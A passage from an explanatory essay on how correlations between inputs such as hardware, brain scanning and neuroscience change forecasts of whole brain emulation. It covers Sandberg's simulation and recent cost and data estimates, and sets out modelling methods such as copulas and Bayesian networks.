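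In percentage points, the error from assuming independence is largest near the middle of the distribution. In relative terms, it is largest in early years. The next table uses two parts whose dates have a correlation of 0.5:

| Chance that each part is ready | Both ready, independent | Both ready, correlation 0.5 | Second ready if the first is, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 13% |
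| 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 81% | 83% | 92% |

For still earlier years, the figure in the last column approaches zero. Meyer calls this a lack of tail dependence. It is a property of the joint normal distribution rather than of correlated dates in general. If one breakthrough could bring both parts forward by decades, learning that the first part was extremely early would make it quite likely that the second was too. The normal distribution would then underestimate the chance of a very early arrival, even with the right correlation.

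### Average dates and spreads

Dependence also changes the average arrival date. In *JCL in a Nutshell*, a presentation on cost and schedule risk, Druker (2010) simulated two friends who leave work at 5:00 and have a table booked for 5:30. Each drive takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 9 minutes.

| Correlation between driving times | Both on time | Average time until both arrive | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
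|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35 minutes | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 34 minutes | 24% |
| 1 (same car) | 50% | 30 minutes | 30% |

The friends have to wait for whichever of them is later. If their delays are unrelated, one friend's fast drive is often wasted because the other is slow. This happens less often when the delays are correlated, so the later arrival comes sooner on average, but its time is less predictable.

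*Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) includes a general formula for the average, which Clark derived in 1961. If two dates have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, it simplifies to

average of the later date = μ + σ √((1 − r) / π)

For two parts that are each expected in 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, the average date when both are ready is about 2056 if they are independent and 2054 if their correlation is 0.5. The same correlation moves the average date when the first part is ready from 2044 to 2046.

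By contrast, correlation hardly moves the middle of a total, such as a project's cost or the combined length of successive steps.

### Comparing available and required computing power

The hardware test follows a different rule, because it compares two quantities. On a logarithmic scale, hardware is sufficient if this gap is above zero:

gap = log(power available) − log(power needed)

If the two logarithms have standard deviations σ_a and σ_n and correlation r, then

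variance of the gap = σ_a² + σ_n² − 2r σ_a σ_n

Positive correlation narrows the distribution of the gap and negative correlation widens it, but neither changes the mean. The effect on the probability of sufficient hardware depends on whether the mean is above or below zero.

For example, suppose each logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. Suppose also that the available power is expected to be two powers of ten below the requirement in an early year and two above it in a late year.

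| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Enough hardware, early year | Enough hardware, late year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.6 | 22% | 78% |
| 0 | 2.1 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9% | 91% |

A wider distribution makes unusual results more likely. This raises the probability that hardware is sufficient in the early year, when sufficient hardware would be unusual, and lowers it in the late year, when a shortfall would be. In a year when the mean gap is zero, the probability is 50% whatever the correlation.

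If funders pay for bigger computers when a project needs them, the correlation between the computing power needed and the power available would be positive. Forecasters' uncertainty about their own optimism makes it negative, so very early and very late hardware dates both become more likely.

### Does shared uncertainty make both extremes more likely?

The Uncertain Future assumes independence, which its builders believed gave too little probability both to extremely early outcomes and to long stagnation. For a group of technologies, this is right if an extreme outcome means that all of them are early or all of them are late. If two technologies have a correlation of 0.5, then in the year when each has a 50% chance of having arrived, there is a 33% chance that both have arrived and a 33% chance that neither has. Under independence, each of these chances would be 25%.

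A technology that needs every one of its parts is late if any part is late, so it doesn't take a general slowdown to delay it. If the distribution for each part stays the same, but positive dependence makes it more likely that all the parts are ready by any given year, the technology becomes less likely to arrive after that year. This kind of dependence therefore can't make the technology's late tail fatter.

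The builders' argument also works if a forecaster has left the shared uncertainty out of each part's own distribution too. Suppose two parts are each expected in 2050, with the errors from the previous section's example. Each date's own error has a standard deviation of 8 years. Adding the shared error raises the standard deviation to 10 years and gives the two dates a correlation of 0.36.

| How the forecaster treats the shared error | Both ready by 2030 | Not both ready by 2070 |
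|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.004% | 1.2% |
| Widens each distribution, but draws the dates independently | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Widens each distribution and correlates the dates | 0.25% | 4.3% |

Both extremes are more likely in the last row than in the first, as the builders expected. But the increase in the late tail comes entirely from widening the distributions. Adding the correlation afterwards shrinks the late tail slightly and makes the early tail about five times as large. The Uncertain Future asked users to enter their full uncertainty about each quantity, so for users who did this, only the correlation (the step from the second row to the third) was missing.

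### A second route

The tool's final forecast also included a second route, AI that doesn't copy the brain. Human-level AI then arrives by a given year if hardware and brain knowledge are both ready, or if the second route has succeeded:

P(AI) = P(hardware and knowledge) + P(second route) − P(all three)

Suppose all three dates are normally distributed around 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years. If they are independent, the probability that at least one route has arrived by 2050 is 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/8 = 62.5%. If only hardware and knowledge are correlated, at 0.5, the first route becomes more likely and the total rises to 66.7%. If instead the second route has a correlation of 0.5 with both hardware and knowledge, which remain independent of each other, the two routes tend to fail together and the total falls to 54.2%. With all three correlations at 0.5, the total is 58.3%.

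The next table compares full independence with this last case in other years:

| Year | Chance of each condition | AI by then, independent | AI by then, all correlations 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 10% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| 2063 | 90% | 98.1% | 95.1% |

The builders' claim holds here for the final forecast, even though the separate distributions stay the same. AI becomes slightly more likely to arrive by 2037, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2063 rises from 1.9% to 4.9%.

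The late tail grows because AI is late only if both routes fail, and a shared cause can make both fail. The routes themselves must be correlated for this to happen. Correlating only hardware and brain knowledge would slightly lower the chance of no AI by 2063, to 1.7%.

The early increase is less reliable. It comes from cases in which the first route has succeeded and the second hasn't yet, so it almost vanishes if the second route is likely to come a decade sooner. Of the two extremes, The Uncertain Future's final forecast was therefore more likely to underestimate long stagnation substantially, at least if the same optimism or general rate of progress affected both routes.

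### When independence does little harm

Independence is a reasonable approximation if one condition is much more demanding than the others. The forecaster in the previous section expected hardware in 2035, scanning in 2040 and neuroscience in 2070, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. By 2070, neuroscience has a 50% chance of being ready, while hardware and scanning each have a more than 99.8% chance. The limits for joint probabilities put the chance of having all three between 49.8% and 50%, whatever the correlation.

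A weak correlation between two conditions also has a limited effect. The square root in the formula for P(A and B) is never more than 1/4, so a correlation of 0.1 between the yes-or-no outcomes changes the answer by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is less than the error in most guesses about future technology. But small changes matter more for rare events. As the pump example shows, a change of far less than one percentage point can multiply their combined probability by ten.

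Risk analysts have looked for more general rules. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, derived expressions to help analysts decide when they can safely ignore correlations between normal or log-normal inputs. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, added, multiplied and divided pairs of inputs with four shapes of distribution. They found that correlation had a relatively small effect overall, but changing the shape of the input distributions could have a large one.

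This is a good reason not to spend months on a correlation while guessing at the distributions. Switching from the "Bostrom" to the "Kurzweil" hardware requirement changed the hardware probability far more than any plausible correlation would have. But Bukowski and colleagues considered only two inputs at a time, and earlier work that they cite found small effects in the main part of the distribution "unless the correlation and variances are large". Correlation may matter more in forecasts of brain emulation, because their uncertainties often span several powers of ten and people often want to know about the extremes.

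### Errors beyond the main forecast

A forecast can have the right overall probability and still mislead people about what to do next. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* is about estimates of products' environmental effects. It reports that ignoring correlations can make the variance of a result too high or too low, though this sometimes has little effect on decisions. Ignoring correlations also changes the sensitivity indices, which show how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each input. Analysts use these indices to choose what to study further, so errors in them can misdirect research money.

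The value of new information is a related problem. Suppose a funder can pay $30 million for a project that returns $100 million if hardware and scanning are both ready by a certain year, and nothing otherwise. In the three-level example, the chance that both are ready was 81% if coarse detail is enough, 25% for middle detail and 1% for fine detail. The overall chance was 33%. Without further information, the funder should expect to gain $3 million by investing.

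If experiments could first reveal the required level of detail, the funder would invest only if coarse detail were enough, which has a probability of 1/4. The expected gain would be 0.25 × (81 − 30) = $12.75 million. The experiments are therefore worth up to $9.75 million.

A funder who assumes independence might think the experiments are informative only about hardware. The funder would then put the chance of scanning at 50% for every level, and the chance of having both at 45%, 25% or 5%. Without the experiments, this funder wouldn't invest, because the chance of success would seem to be only 25%. With them, the funder would again invest only in the coarse case, so the experiments would seem to be worth 0.25 × (45 − 30) = $3.75 million, less than 40% of their true value.

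Dependence can also make a second study less valuable. If the same fact completely determines both the hardware and scanning requirements, an experiment that settles the hardware requirement also settles the scanning requirement. A funder who assumed the two were independent would also pay for a separate scanning study, which would add nothing.

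## Brain emulation forecasts from 2014 to 2026

Sandberg linked some of the inputs in his 2014 simulation forecasting brain emulation and drew the rest independently. Also linking scanning to the level of detail would have changed his median forecast very little, because scanning was rarely the last part to arrive. Since then, computers have become powerful enough to run the less detailed models of the brain, and most of the uncertainty is now about scanning and neuroscience.

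### The simulation step by step

The program runs through the same steps for each of its 100,000 scenarios:

1. It draws a level of detail from the roadmap's scale. The distribution centres on detailed electrophysiology (around level 5), in line with the Oxford workshop, and has a spread of one level.
2. It converts the level into a hardware requirement. The level determines how many neurons, compartments or molecules the model contains and how much computation each one takes.
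3. It draws a budget for computers between $1 million and $1 billion, with every power of ten equally likely.
4. It draws a future for computing. To do this, it takes a random sample of historical records of computing power per dollar, in which some records appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. Each sample gives a different curve.
5. It finds the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power. In some scenarios the curve levels off too soon and that year never comes.
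6. It draws a start year for serious scanning research within the following 30 years, then adds a delay before the first success. The delay is around ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, because Sandberg thought the work comparable to the Human Genome Project.
7. It adds a separate delay for neuroscience to the same start year. This delay has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg thought that nobody would know which past projects to compare the problem with until they had already learned a lot about it.
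8. It takes the latest of the three dates.

### Linked and unlinked inputs

| Inputs | How the model treats them | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail and hardware requirement | The level determines the requirement | Yes |
| Scanning date and neuroscience date | Same start year, separate delays | Yes |
| Level of detail and scanning time | Same distribution of delays at every level | No |
| Level of detail and neuroscience time | Same distribution of delays at every level | No |
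| Computer budget and scanning time | The budget pays only for computers | No |
| Computing power per dollar and energy efficiency | Separate random curves | No |

The scanning and neuroscience dates share a start year, but their correlation is only about 0.2 or 0.3 because the start year varies much less than the neuroscience delay.

Sandberg named several links missing from his model. He expected good scanning methods to speed up neuroscience and vice versa, and suggested adding feedback between them. He also thought a better model might include a budget for scanning. He left out memory because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. He noted that including both would require estimating their correlation.

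Energy use doesn't affect the arrival date, because the model ignores the cost of electricity. Sandberg calculated energy use afterwards by pairing each emulation scenario with a random curve for energy efficiency. Most of the emulations needed much more energy than a living brain, and some needed more than the world's entire electricity production. He pointed out that rapid progress in hardware would probably come with rapid progress in energy efficiency. Independent curves therefore produce too many scenarios in which computers become cheap early but still waste energy.

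### Results under three computing trends

In the scenarios where emulation arrived at all, it had a 25% chance of arriving before 2053, 50% before 2064 and 75% before 2080. The chance of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg thought people would get more warning if hardware came last, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals while they waited for bigger computers. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could arrive suddenly in a field that seemed to have stalled.

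He also ran the model with other assumptions about computing:

| Computing trend | First quarter of arrivals | Median | Third quarter | Hardware never sufficient | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's records, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, scanning 8%, neuroscience 35% |
| William Nordhaus's records, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, scanning 17%, neuroscience 51% |
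| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Never a limit | Mostly hardware |

The Nordhaus version has the earliest median, but the medians leave out the scenarios that fail. With those included, the Nordhaus version gives emulation a 37% chance by 2074, which is less optimistic than the main version's 40% by 2064.

*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post about an earlier draft, objected that Sandberg's curve forces the cost of computing to reach an absolute floor, which it approaches by about 2040. In response, Sandberg added the exponential version, which has no floor, since a rich enough civilisation might keep buying more computing power whatever the physical limits. Removing the floor delayed the median forecast by 51 years. A single exponential follows the slower average growth of the whole historical record and misses the faster growth after 2000.

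Other forecasters have changed their dates for similar reasons. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 the roboticist Hans Moravec had pushed back his forecast and expected computers to match the brain in 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought hardware costs had fallen more slowly since 1990. Grace knew of no evidence for this slowdown and found that recent hardware prices were in line with Moravec's earlier estimates.

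### What a link between scanning and detail would change

Sandberg's program could have given coarse levels short scanning delays and fine levels long ones without changing the overall distribution of scanning dates. This would affect only the scenarios in which hardware and neuroscience are ready but scanning isn't. With his distributions, scanning has about a 97% chance of being ready by 2064, so this change could raise the chance of emulation by that year from 50% to at most 53%. That would bring the median forward by less than two years, whereas the choice of computing trend moved it by up to 56 years.

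Linking scanning to the level matters more for early dates. Scanning has only about a 49% chance of being ready by 2040, so the link could raise the chance of emulation by then from 2.4% to as much as 5%.

A realistic link might also spread out the scanning dates more, since very fine levels could take many decades to scan. Much of that extra time would not change the result, because the hardware for those levels would also arrive late.

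Missing links have a larger effect on what happens after the first emulation. Sandberg calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run when the technology arrives. A quarter of the results are above several billion, and a tenth are above 10¹⁶. The most extreme come from scenarios in which a simple model of the brain is enough but the breakthrough comes long after computers could run it. If a simple model also made scanning easier, fewer of these scenarios would have to wait for a scan. But if simple models require more understanding of the brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom believed, more of the scenarios would have to wait for neuroscience.

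### Computing power against the need

Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirement as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which level of detail is necessary. Available computing power is much easier to measure. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, slightly more than the roadmap's figure for level 4. xAI's Colossus cluster, built to train AI, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ with its first 100,000 chips, though at a lower numerical precision.

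Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data, has grown only 1.6-fold. The table starts from 10²⁰ operations per second in 2025 and extends both trends for a fixed number of chips.

| Level | Operations per second needed | Shortfall in 2025 | Ready if speed grows with processing | Ready if speed grows with memory bandwidth |
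|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | None | Already | Already |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 100 times | 2033 | 2045 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 100,000 times | 2046 | 2074 |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | A million times | 2050 | 2084 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | Ten million times | 2054 | 2094 |

These dates are rough. A cluster ten times larger would bring the dates in the processing column forward by about four years. But real simulations run well below a computer's peak speed because their chips spend so much time exchanging data. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train AI. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the model averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten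 times fewer than a real brain.

Sandberg's reason for leaving out memory no longer holds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer from 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Forecasts that extrapolate operations per dollar will therefore tend to give too early a date for adequate hardware.

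Event-driven simulation could also reduce the computing needed. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, even when nothing is happening, but an event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the requirement by a few orders of magnitude, although it helps less in dense networks where many neurons fire at once.

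Level 5 also covers a wide range of models. The roadmap's 10¹⁵ compartments come to nearly 12,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a cluster like Colossus would be roughly sufficient for a version with five per neuron, but warned that a realistic model might need hundreds. Hardware may therefore be inadequate for the more detailed models at level 5 and for everything from level 6 upwards.

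Forecasters also disagree widely about running costs. In response to the question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* on the forecasting site Metaculus, 41 people estimated that one hour of the first emulation's experience would cost about $5,300, with a range from $90 to $236,000. The cost depends on how detailed the emulation is and when it is achieved, and both are uncertain. If scanning or neuroscience is ready decades later than the hardware, even a detailed emulation could be cheap to run by the time it works.

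### Scanning and recording

A scanner for brain emulation has to capture far more than any existing project has attempted. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running day and night, would need about four years to image one mouse brain. Imaging a human brain in a decade would take roughly 30,000 microscopes. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so the instruments alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

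Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. LICONN, a version published in 2025, lets an ordinary light microscope trace neurons and show some gap junctions. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, which is a sixth to a twelfth of the working speed of the fastest electron microscopes. Faster optics could make it as fast as they are, but nobody has tried the method on anything close to a whole human brain.

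Until recently, the largest cost was proofreading, in which people correct the mistakes software makes when it traces neurons through the images after imaging. This can take 40 hours for one complicated mouse neuron. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at $7–21 billion. In 2025, researchers at Google introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. Schons now thinks a complete mouse wiring diagram could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. Scaling this up at current prices gives about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram.

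A wiring diagram still leaves out how the neurons behave, and recordings from living brains are far from complete. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), compares the best results for five species:

| Species | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | 50% | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 70–80%, about once a second | Scanned, proofreading under way |
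| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | 1% | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | Small parts |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | Small parts |

Mapping a brain's wiring and recording its activity can progress at different rates. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record the activity of most of their neurons. The fly's neurons are small and densely packed, which makes them hard to distinguish in a living brain, but scientists have traced all of them in dead tissue.

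For mammals, recording is much further behind. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. The best methods now manage around 20 million, a rate that has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that growth continues, it will be possible to record a whole mouse brain in roughly 40 years and a human one in 85. These estimates may be optimistic, because light doesn't penetrate far into brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be possible.

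### Is data the main barrier?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The best evidence is the roundworm. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Yet no model convincingly reproduces the worm's behaviour, decades after biologists mapped its wiring.

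The conclusion is less certain for the human brain. The summary also proposes projects to funders, costing from $100,000 to more than $10 billion, many of which would collect data. More importantly, Schons places a biologically faithful emulation between levels 5 and 7 of the roadmap's scale. By the roadmap's estimates, those levels need between a hundred and a million times as much computing power as Colossus offered. Schons expects demand from AI to improve hardware without special effort. If processing speed continues to triple every two years, level 7 would become affordable in about 2050, slightly later than his optimistic date for a human emulation. If memory bandwidth is the limiting factor, it would take several decades longer.

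Results from 2026 support the conclusion for small brains. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. The fly walked and groomed itself, but it couldn't form memories because the model had no rules for how synapses change with experience, which a faster computer wouldn't supply. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that scientists at Stanford plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain. Questions remain about whether the model would be feasible or useful.

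### The cost calculator

Zanichelli and colleagues also published a cost calculator for brain emulation projects. Users choose an animal and an imaging method and get a breakdown of the costs. The formulas and data are public, so anyone can change an assumption and see the effect.

In the calculator, the choice of imaging method determines several costs at once. But its published description mentions no probability distributions or correlations, so it seems to use one set of inputs at a time. The related budget for a mouse wiring diagram fixes many inputs to make the imaging methods comparable. For example, it assumes a five-year project with $50 million for microscopes and 1,000 GPUs.

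This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it can't show how likely a project is to exceed its budget. If the tissue needed twice as many molecular labels as expected, the costs of staining, imaging and storage would all rise together. A user could enter those three changes by hand, but to get a probability, someone would have to extend the public code to draw many sets of correlated inputs.

### New forecasts with a different structure

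In Schons's optimistic forecast, a convincing emulation of a mouse arrives in the 2030s and one of a human by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He allows that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The first emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't preserve anyone's memories or personality.

In Sandberg's model, hardware, scanning and neuroscience progress in parallel, and emulation becomes possible once the slowest is ready. Schons instead describes a sequence in which researchers first emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, which he expects to take three to eight years. They use it to learn what data a larger model needs, then move on to a mouse and finally a human. Delays in a sequence add up, so if the fly takes ten years longer than expected, human emulation also comes about ten years later,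 unless later stages make up the time. A problem that affects every stage, such as a shortage of funding, adds a delay at each one.

In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for the human brain. This adds little independent support, since the article was about the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which one of the institute's researchers had helped to write.

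### When hardware is almost certain

Suppose that by some year hardware has a 98% chance of being ready and scanning has a 30% chance. The chance that both are ready is 29.4% if they are independent, and between 28% and 30% whatever the dependence between them. The correlation between hardware and scanning, The Uncertain Future's main example of a missing link, therefore has almost no effect here.

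However, the 98% has to be an average over every level of detail that the forecaster considers possible. Suppose the chances are these:

| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this level is necessary | 40% | 40% | 20% | |
| Hardware ready | 98% | 60% | 2% | 64% |
| Scanning ready | 45% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Both ready | 44% | 15% | 0.2% | 24% |

Here the chance of having both must lie between 0% and 30%, and multiplying the overall figures gives 19% instead of the correct 24%. A forecaster can ignore the link between hardware and scanning only if they are nearly sure that level 4, or a simple form of level 5, will be enough.

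For that forecaster, the correlation between scanning and neuroscience matters much more. If each has a 30% chance of being ready, the chance that both are ready is 9% when the two are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 30% depending on how they are correlated.

### Are scanning and neuroscience "largely independent"?

A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides emulation into two "largely independent" challenges. One is scanning a particular brain. The other, which the essay calls functionalization, is working out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time.

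This division makes sense because the two challenges need different laboratories and experiments. Scanning depends on staining, slicing and microscopes. Researchers could learn the rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. The field would pay most of this only once, whereas every new brain needs its own scan, at perhaps $4 billion with improved microscopes.

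But the uncertainties about two separate tasks can be linked. The essay itself points out that if neurons need more complicated models, the scan must collect more information about each one. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly expect the necessary complexity of the models to determine both what data to collect and how much computing power to buy.

For example, suppose there is an even chance that a few simple measurements of each neuron are enough. If they are, scanning and neuroscience each have a 50% chance of being ready by a certain year. If the model needs many molecular details, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each still has a 30% chance, but the chance that both are ready is

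0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13

A forecaster who assumed independence would estimate 9%. The true chance, 13%, is only four percentage points higher, but it is almost one and a half times the estimate.

The order of the work creates a second link. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later discover that they needed data on another protein, they can't scan the same brain again. In the essay's forecast, they therefore get initial results on how neurons work, test the whole process on mice and only then scan a human. If they follow this order, a delay in neuroscience will delay the human scan, even if the microscopes are ready.

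The shortage of recordings creates a third. Since nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest predicting how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. In the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength. To train such a model, researchers need tissue recorded alive and then scanned. Cheaper scanning would provide more of these examples and speed up neuroscience. If the method works, it would also show which molecules a human scan has to include. Schons calls the idea speculative, and it could fail if the recordings are too short or miss too many brain states.

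Neuroscience may depend on hardware too. According to the essay, researchers could learn the rules by simulating small parts of neurons molecule by molecule. With current methods, this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment. Cheaper computing or better algorithms could make such simulations worthwhile, so hardware might still affect when emulation arrives, even after it is good enough to run one.

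"Largely independent" therefore fairly describes the uncertainty that remains once researchers have settled which details matter and in what order to do the work. They haven't settled these questions as of 2026, so forecasters should expect good news about one challenge to be good news about the other. The main exception would be a discovery that emulation needs a very fine model of the brain, if such models also need less theory.

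### How much AI tools link the dates

Faster progress in AI should bring the scanning and neuroscience dates forward together, but its effect on scanning has a limit. Schons estimated that proofreading could easily cost 50 times as much as all the other steps in making a wiring diagram. If so, cutting the cost of proofreading 84-fold would make the whole process about 32 times cheaper, and even free proofreading would make it only 51 times cheaper. After the 84-fold cut, the other steps would account for nearly two thirds of the remaining cost, and many of them involve chemistry and tissue handling.

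For this reason, Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Tissue takes time to stain and expand, however good the software is. A forecaster could represent this by letting AI progress greatly shorten tracing and model fitting but only slightly shorten tissue preparation. The scanning and neuroscience dates would still be correlated, but less strongly than if AI accelerated everything equally.

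Scanning might also succeed without better tracing software. E11 Bio, a research nonprofit, is developing protein barcodes that give each neuron its own combination of labels, so researchers can identify a neuron even where the trace is broken. The barcodes offer a second possible solution to the proofreading problem, so disappointing progress in AI would be less likely to delay a mouse wiring diagram. But researchers have to alter the neurons genetically while the animal is alive, which is much harder to do in people. Forecasts for a human brain should therefore assume a closer link between progress in scanning and progress in AI than forecasts for a mouse brain do.

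## Ways to build dependence into a forecast

Forecasters can model dependence between inputs in several ways. If they can name a fact that affects more than one input, they can model it directly. Otherwise they can choose a correlation, or estimate each input in turn given the ones before it. If they know too little for any of these, they can calculate the range of results that different kinds of dependence would allow.

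### Modelling the shared cause

For brain emulation, the main shared cause is the level of detail. The forecaster gives each level a probability, and then gives a distribution for the hardware requirement and another for the scanning date at each level. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats these steps:

1. Draw a level of detail.
2. Draw a hardware requirement from the distribution for that level.
3. Draw a scanning date from the distribution for the same level.
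4. Calculate the outcome and record it.

In the following example, the hardware figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and the other numbers are invented. The standard deviation at each level is one power of ten for hardware and eight years for scanning.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this level is necessary | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Central hardware requirement (operations per second) | 10¹⁸ | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
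| Central scanning date | 2040 | 2040 | 2060 |

Suppose the program draws 0.91 from the numbers between 0 and 1. That is in the top 20%, so the scenario uses level 6. If the hardware draw is then half a standard deviation below its centre and the scanning draw is a quarter of a standard deviation above its centre, the scenario's hardware requirement is 10²⁴·⁵ operations per second and its scanning date is 2062.

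Over many scenarios, the model produces a correlation of 0.49 between the two quantities, although the forecaster never chose that number. It also produces the overall distributions for hardware and scanning, so the forecaster should check that they look reasonable.

This model is a small Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Rayhawk and colleagues used for The Uncertain Future. One arrow runs from the level of detail to the hardware requirement and another runs from the level of detail to the scanning date. Bayesian networks are also the most common choice when experts supply the dependence, making up 61% of the models in the 53 published case studies that Werner and colleagues found.

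The method captures only the causes that the forecaster includes. If optimism also affects both inputs, the model must include it as a second shared cause. Adding causes increases the number of questions to answer, because an input that depends on three causes, each with three possible values, needs 27 separate distributions.

For yes-or-no events, a noisy-OR gate is a shortcut that needs only one probability per cause. The forecaster estimates how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself and assumes that the causes act independently. If a funding cut alone has a 50% chance of delaying a scan and a staining problem alone has a 40% chance, the chance of a delay when both occur is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. A "leaky" version adds a probability for causes outside the model.

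Werner and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this shortcut. Participants used a simulation to learn how three invented causes produced anti-gravity in an unknown type of rock, then estimated the probabilities. Their estimates were most accurate when they answered the leaky noisy-OR questions and least accurate when they estimated every conditional probability directly.

### Imposing a correlation with a copula

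Forecasters who can't name a shared cause, or who think there are too many to list, can choose a correlation instead. A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, G(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, and C is the copula. If X and Y are independent, C multiplies the two probabilities. The Gaussian copula uses the dependence of a joint normal distribution, but the marginals can have any shape.

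The forecaster supplies the marginals and a rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of one set of values matches the order of the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, it is unaffected by the shapes of the marginals. Ferson and colleagues give an example with one uniform and one log-normal quantity. If the two always rise together, their rank correlation is 1, but their ordinary correlation can't exceed about 0.7.

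Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe how to simulate from a Gaussian copula. Suppose the hardware requirement has The Uncertain Future's "Bostrom" distribution, centred on 10¹⁹·³ with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. The scanning date is equally likely to fall at any time from 2035 to 2065, and the rank correlation ρ is 0.5. One draw goes like this:

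1. Convert the rank correlation into a correlation for normal variables: r = 2 sin(πρ/6) = 0.518.
2. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, say 1.00 and −0.40.
3. Keep the first and mix the two to get a new second number: 0.518 × 1.00 + √(1 − 0.518²) × (−0.40) = 0.18.
4. Convert both to percentiles. In a standard normal distribution, 1.00 is at the 84th percentile and 0.18 is at the 57th.
5. Find those percentiles in the marginal distributions. The hardware requirement is 10²²·³ operations per second and the scanning date is 2052.

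Without the mixing in step 3, the second number would have stayed at −0.40, the 34th percentile, and the scanning date would have been 2045. The high hardware requirement therefore delayed the scanning date by seven years. Repeating the procedure produces a set of scenarios with the chosen marginals and rank correlation.

### Reordering existing draws

Some forecasters already have thousands of draws for each input, perhaps from separate models, but no correlation between them. The Iman–Conover method, which Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published in 1982, adds one by changing which draws appear together:

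1. Put the draws for each input in a separate column.
2. Make a second table of the same size from a fixed list of numbers, known as scores. Shuffle each column of scores separately.
3. Mix the columns of scores so that they have the desired correlation.
4. Reorder each input column to match its scores, so that the largest value is in the same row as the largest score, and so on.

Five invented scenarios show the effect. To keep the example simple, the hardware column stays in its original order.

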